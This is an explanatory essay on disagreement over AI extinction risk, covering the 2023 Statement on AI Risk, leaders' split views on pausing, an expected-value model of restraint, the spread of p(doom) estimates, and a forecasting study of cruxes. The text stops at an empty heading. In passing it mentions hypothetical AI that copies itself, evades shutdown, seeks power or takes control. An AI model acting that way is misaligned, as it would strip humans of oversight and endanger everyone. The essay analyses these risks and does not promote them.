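# Agreement on avoiding extinction and disagreement over acceptable AI risk

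## The shared aim of survival and the questions it leaves open

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI causes the death of every human within a stated period. Many of the people who build AI think this probability is high enough to matter, but they disagree sharply about what to do about it. The best-known expression of their common ground is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organization, published on May 30, 2023. It states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

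On a plain reading, anyone who signs this sentence accepts that AI could kill everyone, that people can lower the chance, and that the work belongs on the same list as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability, date, account of how the deaths would come about, or instruction to any government or company. The organizers went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the same level of effort that the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, but the signatories had put their names only to the sentence.

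Hundreds of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The heads of companies racing to build the most capable systems also signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Two months earlier, Bengio had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, which called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then". Bengio and Amodei could therefore sign the same sentence while disagreeing about the most prominent policy proposal of that spring.

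By the autumn of 2026, Bengio and Amodei were giving safety-minded researchers opposite advice about working at frontier AI companies. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged them to quit the firms that build the most advanced models. He rejected the arguments that the United States must build advanced AI before China does and that one American company must build it before the others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He defended founding Anthropic by arguing that a careful company pulls its competitors toward better practices, partly by hiring people who care about those practices.

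Hinton and Altman take other positions. In an interview summarized by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton said that AI development will not stop and that AI is too valuable in science, medicine and education to refuse, but that companies should have to prove a system safe before release, as drug makers do. He and Bengio also joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Altman supported "pacing", deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development, and said its drawbacks would be worth accepting, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). By then all four wanted some outside check on the companies, so they are closer than the quarrel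 over quitting suggests, but they still disagree about who should build what and how fast.

### An aim without a policy

The 2023 sentence was deliberately brief. Hendrycks told Fortune (2023) that longer statements can bury the core message and that "people might object to small details". Fortune guessed that the lack of detail attracted Altman and Amodei because it left their future options open. The wording did leave those options open, whether or not that was their motive. According to Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, around the same time Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license AI developers, and also threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it "overregulated" AI.

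Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, told Fast Company that he could also sign because the sentence was "a tent large enough to include me". He wrote that it sounds equally true to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless humanity makes a vast and desperate effort.

Two days after the statement's release, the security expert Bruce Schneier, a signatory, wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. His *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* explained that he had read the statement as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons and calling for similar effort, which he considered a low bar. He conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". One signature proves little about the several hundred others, but it does show that the list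 of names can't be read as a list of people who share a belief about the danger, let alone agree on a remedy.

This agreement is thin, because people can share an aim, such as survival, without agreeing on probabilities, priorities or means. A policy must also specify who does what, by when, and who bears the burden. The pause letter of March 2023 specified most of this, calling on all laboratories to stop training systems above the level of GPT-4 for six months. Because it was this specific, a person who wanted humanity to survive could still think it a bad idea. The same holds for the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes beside the two earlier texts. Hinton drew a similar distinction between interest and action when he spoke to the BBC in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近*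 (2026), he said that all countries share an interest in preventing AI from replacing humans and will cooperate in the end, and he wondered only whether they would do so in time.

Some of the disagreement begins with the word "catastrophe". Extinction means that nobody is left. An existential catastrophe is a wider category that covers extinction as well as any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, for example through lasting loss of control to AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, warned that humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better methods, and that "most people could die" as a result. That outcome would leave survivors, so it would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

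"P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, but people differ on what counts as doom and by when. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which quoted Christiano's warning, also reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, and that Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Because these estimates are for different outcomes, nobody can tell from the numbers alone which man is more worried.

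### From a probability to a decision

A little algebra helps separate the disputes. Let p0 be the probability of catastrophe if AI development continues as planned, and p1 the probability under some restraint, such as a two-year delay. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens and C the loss from the restraint itself, measured in the same unit. C includes money and any benefits delayed or lost.

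A decision rule turns beliefs about outcomes and their likelihood into a choice. The most familiar one compares expected values, where the expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Continuing as planned has an expected loss of p0 × L. The restraint has an expected loss of p1 × L, plus the cost C, which for simplicity people pay whether or not a catastrophe follows. The restraint is therefore worth it when p0 × L is greater than p1 × L + C, or

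(p0 − p1) × L > C.

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even risk reduction, C/L. To be justified, the delay has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than this amount. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, the reduction has to be more than a tenth of a percentage point.

p0 alone is therefore rarely enough to judge whether a restraint is worthwhile. Someone who puts p0 at 50% should still oppose a costly restraint that leaves it at 50%. If L is 1,000 times C, someone who puts p0 at 1% should support a restraint that removes the whole risk, because the expected gain is ten times the cost. Public argument about AI concentrates on p(doom), which is at best an estimate of p0. The two often differ somewhat, since a person who says "10%" may already be allowing for the restraints they expect governments to adopt.

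Most of the real disagreements are about terms in the inequality. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly". That claim makes p0 depend on how developers behave, and he has objected elsewhere to describing AI as a dice throw with a fixed chance of disaster. Bengio told the same meeting, according to the text of *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, that the companies admit to catastrophic risks and offer "no convincing technical solutions". Both men might accept that careful development would be far safer than careless development, but they disagree about whether the current plan is careful.

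Amodei's case against the 2023 pause is that p0 − p1 was small. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time, since researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the day. On that view, the pause would have had drawbacks and hardly any effect on the risk. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn enough from the models that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. The aim of survival played no part in this change of mind about slowing down. His other argument, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, is partly a claim that a pause by democracies alone could make p1 higher than p0.

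C includes the benefits of AI that would be lost through delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. If AI would bring cures sooner, any delay would mean more deaths of this kind, and C includes them. L might count only the eight billion people now alive, or also all the generations who would otherwise have followed them. Including those generations can make L so large that C hardly matters.

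People can also reject the inequality itself. Bengio summed up the speeches that he, Altman and Amodei gave to the Security Council with the line "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this rule forbids any activity with a p0 above zero, whatever its benefits. The three probably do not all hold it. Two months later Amodei wrote that nobody can reduce risks to zero, though the right choices can make them very small, and his company went on building models.

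### Three invented disagreements

In each of the three cases below, two people consider the same proposal, a two-year delay in training more capable systems. All six people want humanity to survive and use the expected-value rule. The numbers are made up.

| Person | p0 | p1 | L | (p0 − p1) × L | Supports the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 3% | 100 × C | 2 × C | Yes |
| Ben | 5% | 3% | 25 × C | 0.5 × C | No |
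| Carla | 10% | 6% | 50 × C | 2 × C | Yes |
| Dev | 1% | 0.6% | 50 × C | 0.2 × C | No |
| Elena | 10% | 5% | 50 × C | 2.5 × C | Yes |
| Farid | 10% | 12% | 50 × C | −1 × C | No |

Ana and Ben agree on every fact about AI and about the delay, so more research on AI systems will not resolve their disagreement. Ben tolerates more risk in the sense that he gives more weight to what would be lost by delaying, perhaps because he has a sick child or cares less about generations who don't exist yet. A third person might refuse to multiply probabilities by stakes and instead forbid anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. She would reject both the current plan, at 5%, and the delay, which leaves 3%, and would ask for something stricter than Ana wants.

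Carla and Dev have the same tolerance and agree that the delay would remove two-fifths of the risk. But Dev's p0 is a tenth of Carla's, so for him the reduction is too small to justify the delay. Evidence about AI could change either one's view, such as a serious incident or a reliable way to check a model's goals.

Elena and Farid would give the same estimate of p(doom), but they disagree about what the delay would do. Elena expects safety research to catch up during it. Farid expects less careful developers to overtake the ones who comply, so he would consider the delay harmful even if it cost nothing. To change his mind, he would need evidence about rivals and enforcement, which laboratory tests of a model cannot provide.

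In a public debate, all three pairs look alike because each has one person for the delay and one against. Ana may well accuse Ben of denying the danger, even though he rates it the same as she does.

### People who reject the priority

The 2023 sentence had wide but not universal support. The Center for AI Safety noted that no leaders from Meta had signed it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed it either. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and he doubts that a superintelligent machine would have any drive to preserve itself.

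Other critics mostly did not dispute the probability of extinction but objected to ranking it as a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. They said AI already does concentrated harm, while runaway AI is some way off, as they thought most signatories believed. They also warned that the regulations industry leaders were proposing would entrench those leaders' power. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company that she would believe the executives were not just acting once they quit their jobs and unplugged the data centers. She thought the talk of extinction drew attention away from displaced workers and privacy violations.

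All of these critics cared about human survival. In terms of the inequality, they held that p0 was low or the danger distant, and that C should include the neglect of present harms and the power that new rules would give incumbents. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety answered the concern about present harms by saying that societies must deal with the harms people already feel and also prepare for worse ones. But attention and legislative time are limited, and the two efforts may well compete for them. The argument that the danger is distant has since weakened. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. The worry about entrenched power doesn't depend on when the danger arrives, and faster progress by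 a handful of companies strengthens it.

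## How far apart estimates of AI catastrophe are, and what they measure

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from under 0.01% to 99.9%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the lowest to Yann LeCun and the highest to Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Some of that gap is disagreement about the risk, but the people giving these numbers often had different events and periods in mind. They also made different assumptions about whether governments would step in.

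### The figures of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). He accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", and his post drew over 110 million views, Axios reported. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, putting the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. He also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

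Reporters then cited older estimates alongside Hubinger's, which was the only one with a deadline. Hinton had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and in 2025 Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going very badly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another version of Amodei's estimate, a 10–25% chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Such an outcome could leave billions of people alive.

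Other researchers gave their views publicly around the same time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

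### What larger groups have answered

The most cited survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in the preprint that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

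O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyzed a larger sample of 4,260 researchers, who answered in June and July 2024. They chose not to ask for probabilities because they think these hide the uncertainty and variety of scientists' opinions. Instead, they asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. This is good evidence that extinction was not most researchers' main worry in 2024. It doesn't contradict the 5% median, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening.

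In a survey of AI researchers published in November 2026, more than half of the respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. A researcher could hold that policy preference with a p(doom) of 1% or 50%, so the 2023 answers remain the main source for the wider field's probability estimates.

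The highest estimates from any professional group come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, so these figures also include the risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, though AI probably accounts for most of the total.

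Lower figures come from 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. According to Hadshar, they wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts from June to October. The organizers counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%.

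| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | median 3% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | none | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | median 25%, mean 34% |
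| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction from AI | ten years | over 10% |
| Hinton | before September 2026 | Extinction from AI | none reported | 10–20% |
| Musk | before September 2026 | AI catastrophe, loosely defined | none reported | up to 20% |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | none reported | 25% |

People outside the field have also given answers, but not in a form that fits the table. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, as SmarterArticles reports. "Somewhat likely" doesn't correspond to a known percentage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, part of a project supported by the Future of Life Institute, covers 111 national security practitioners. About 61% of them put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the risk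 threshold they would set for pressing on with American leadership in AI, according to the Institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. That figure depends on both their probability estimates and their tolerance for risk, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

### How much the wording matters

In the 2022 tournament, the same people estimated the chances of two different disasters. The AI experts' median was 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and 3% for extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Each group's median was therefore four to six times as high for the first disaster as for extinction.

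Disempowerment is harder to define than death. One respondent at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on events. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction. If someone thinks AI has a 35% chance of taking control, and that a takeover would have a 25% chance of leading to extinction, their p(doom) is 35% or about 9%, depending on whether the question is about takeover or extinction.

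People who repeat the figures often drop the distinction between extinction and disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls one result of the 2023 survey "extinction risk", although the question also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, warns against this shorthand in its *FAQ*. It acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability researchers gave was for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share was low.

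Estimates of extinction risk depend partly on whether the question assumes that advanced AI will be built. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question asked about extinction from any cause, so the comparison is a little rough. Estimates made without the assumption are lowered to account for the chance that such AI arrives late or never. AI has advanced so fast since 2022 that this adjustment now looks too large in the tournament's headline figures.

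Assumptions about policy matter at least as much, and speakers state them less often. Williams did say that he assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience who answered a version of the 2023 question that added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development. Their mean answer was 50.5%, though the added words are only one of several possible reasons for that figure. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 20% on the present course and 2% after a strong government response, and considers the response as likely as not. Her overall estimate is 11%. If she gives only that figure, a listener who takes it as her estimate of the risk of carrying on as planned (the p0 of the earlier inequality) will be too low by almost half.

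Even the format of the answer can change the result. In one experiment by the tournament's organizers, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about AI's effects on society give similar or slightly higher numbers than people who haven't. That is a fair answer, but the 2023 survey's own medians are inconsistent. The median was 10% when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause, and 5% when it allowed any cause involving AI advances, although a narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual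 gave contradictory answers.

Differences in wording cannot explain all of the gap between estimates, because the superforecasters and the experts also disagreed about what AI is likely to do. They answered the same question about the same year, and after months of trying to persuade each other, their estimates still differed about eightfold.

### Converting between ten years and a century

Hubinger's figure covers ten years and the summit's runs to 2100. To compare them, one has to assume something about how the risk spreads over time. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of catastrophe is the same each year, given that none has happened yet. Call this yearly chance h. Humanity survives one year with probability 1 − h and ten years with probability (1 − h)^10, so a 10% risk in a decade means

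1 − (1 − h)^10 = 0.10.

This gives h ≈ 1.05%, or about 1% a year. If the hazard then stays at that level, the risk reaches about 54% by 2100 and 65% over a full century. On the same assumption, the summit's median of 25% by 2100 is equivalent to about 4% per decade. Hubinger's "over 10%" therefore implies a higher risk than the summit's median, even though the figure is smaller.

Assuming a constant hazard is convenient but probably wrong for AI. The risk may be highest in the years when companies first build systems they can't control. If humanity gets through those years with reliable methods of control, the yearly risk could fall close to zero, and Hubinger's risk for the century might be only slightly higher than his risk for the decade. The experts' medians in the 2022 tournament imply a mild peak of this kind. They put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by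 2050 and 3% by 2100, or roughly 0.05 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.04 a year after that.

A deadline made little difference to researchers' estimates in the 2023 survey. The mean was 16.2% without one and 14.4% for the next hundred years. Perhaps the researchers expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or perhaps they gave the deadline little thought. Commentators can also be careless with deadlines. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but then restates it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. The same probability over that shorter period would more than double the yearly risk.

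### Who gives the answers

People who conclude that AI might end humanity are more likely to work on the problem, and so to be invited to summits about it. The attendees' 25% is therefore a good guide to what specialists in existential risk believe, but a poor one to what AI researchers in general believe. Some readers of the results also complained that the organizers had drawn mainly on one circle of like-minded groups. The Harvard audience had likewise chosen to attend an event about the subject. This self-selection doesn't make their estimates wrong, because specialists may worry more as a result of what they know, though a skeptic could reply that they studied the subject only because they were already worried.

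The 2023 survey reached a wider group, but only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined because of how the survey framed its questions. If many others declined for the same reason, the results would be too high. AI Impacts responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Its best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5%. This makes it very unlikely that worried volunteers produced the headline figure, though it doesn't show what the other 85% would have answered.

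Selection may also work in the other direction, because researchers who are convinced that AI will kill everyone have a strong reason not to publish papers that advance it. A survey of authors at AI conferences would then miss some of the most worried people. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. Shendruk made the same argument during the September 2026 debate, quoting their view that forecasters "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models". On this argument, estimates of AI extinction have none of the few foundations that usually make a probability trustworthy.

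A probability estimate can be based on a reference class, a set of similar past cases that show how often an event occurs. Airline safety figures, for example, are based on a century of flights and crashes. No species has ever built a machine more intelligent than itself, so there are no past cases to count. Forecasters can use loose comparisons, such as earlier technologies or one species displacing another, but these give very different answers, and nobody can show which is right.

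A tested theory can support a prediction even when there are no past cases. Astronomers can calculate whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, even if no asteroid like it ever has, because the laws of motion have been tested thoroughly. There is no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. Benthall adds that parts of the question belong to other sciences. For example, whether AI could help somebody make a virus that kills everyone depends on whether such a virus is possible, which is outside AI researchers' expertise.

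A forecaster might also earn trust through a track record, but superforecasters earned theirs on events that came due within a few years. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, so the tournament rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk, but this is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because skill at predicting other people's opinions may be unrelated to accuracy about AI. It would also take hundreds of resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 1% forecasts are sound from one who should be saying 0.1%, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Shendruk points out that the 2023 survey's own paper reports signs that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters.

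Shendruk thinks pooling guesses does not make them more reliable, because an average of baseless numbers is also baseless. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers and got an answer of about 10%. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about p(doom), so their agreement adds hardly any evidence. Hinton told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just making a wild guess", a remark quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Axios noted that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but a newspaper reader is likely to take it as a measurement.

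### Replies to the argument

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, accepts much of this. She wrote in the group's FAQ that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates, and that the best response is often to study the problem urgently rather than act on the exact figures. She also argued that there is no alternative to guessing, because every policy already relies on a guess about what will happen.

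The inequality from the previous section makes her point precise. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay, a government that compares expected values and rejects the delay is acting as if the delay would reduce the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points, the break-even value. Even if its officials have never heard of p(doom), their choice implies a number with no better foundation than Hubinger's. This reply works only against people who use expected values. Critics can answer that governments should use a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities, such as some versions of the precautionary principle.

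A wide range of risk estimates can also settle some decisions without anyone trusting a single figure. Suppose the risk on the present course is between 1% and 30%, and a proposed safety rule would remove a tenth of it. The rule would then reduce the risk by between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. If a reduction of 0.05 points is enough to justify the rule, it is worth adopting anywhere in the range. If 5 points are needed, it is not worth adopting anywhere in the range, and even people who put the risk at 30% should look for a better policy. If 1 point is needed, the decision depends on where in the range the risk lies. The weakness of this method is that someone has to defend the ends of the range. If the range extends down to the superforecasters' 0.38%, the rule would remove only 0.038 points at the bottom, which is too little to meet even the 0.05-point threshold. Over the full published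 range, from under 0.01% to 99.9%, the decision on almost any policy with substantial drawbacks would depend on where the risk lies.

People can also agree on a priority while their risk estimates differ widely. The tournament's organizers asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, though their median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed about eightfold. They disagreed about AI's rank only when the organizers asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these threats. The experts still put AI first, but the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of it.

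## Why people with the same aim and evidence disagree about the probability

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the 2022 tournament materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the case for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. To investigate, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes that study in full.

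### Eight weeks of organized argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and work out what evidence would change their minds. The organizers picked eleven "skeptics" from the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to put that chance above 10%. To find them, the organizers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

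The skeptics read a series of essays on transformative AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists in three seminars. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, and the two summarized each other's views.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A lasting loss of control to AI would not count if most people survived.

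The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4's release. The final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the skeptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned, so the highest skeptic and the lowest concerned participant were close, although the group medians were far apart.

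Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this disagreement. In the 2023 study's closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments in roughly the terms the other side used. It isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration to leave participants' views unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in such collaborations on other subjects. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The 2023 study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. It is much better evidence about what the disagreement consists of.

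### What would change their minds

Participants and organizers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Nearly all of the ones they tested would have an answer by 2030. For each of these, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and what their probability of catastrophe would be if it were.

The organizers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much of a person's uncertainty about catastrophe the answer would remove on average. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

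H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

with logarithms to base 10. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. If q is the chance of a yes, and p_yes and p_no are the person's estimates of catastrophe after each answer, then

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p_yes) + (1 − q) × H(p_no)].

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, an invented forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 15.7% if this doesn't happen, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. Her uncertainty is now 0.2173. It would rise to 0.2575 if AI does this and fall to 0.1887 if it doesn't, giving a probability-weighted average of 0.2128. The value of information is the difference between 0.2173 and this average, about 0.0045, or 2% of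 what she would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

That 2% is about what the best questions scored for the concerned group. A question can score low even if a yes would greatly change someone's forecast, because they may think a yes is very unlikely. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two separate disasters with a rising death toll by 2030. But they saw only a 0.25% chance of this, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer.

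The table gives group medians for some of the questions. Each median was calculated separately, so the estimates in a row need not average out as Alice's do.

| By 2030 | Chance of a yes: concerned / skeptics | Concerned estimate of catastrophe after yes / no | Skeptics' estimate after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
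| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year or more | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
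| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of six months or more | 5% / 3% | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The groups' other top questions did not overlap. The concerned participants' questions were about alignment, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median estimate to 2% and leave the skeptics' median unchanged. Research that settles one group's doubts could therefore have no effect on the other group's estimates.

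Most participants considered both the direct effect of an enforced international pause and everything else it would imply about the world, including how alarmed governments must have become. The fall from 22% to 9% is therefore not an estimate of what a pause would achieve, which would be the difference between p0 and p1, the risks without and with a restraint.

The question most likely to bring the skeptical and concerned groups together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models can replicate and avoid shutdown "in the wild". Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, were a typical pair. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and would barely change it after either answer. Yael put it at 22.9%, and would raise it to 30.5% after a yes or lower it to 19.4% after a no. Their gap of 22.7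 percentage points would therefore grow to about 30 after a yes and shrink to about 19 after a no. Since both thought a no more likely, they could expect the gap to shrink by about one point on average. The best question in the study would remove about 5% of the disagreement, mostly because concerned participants would lower their estimates.

### Agreement over a thousand years

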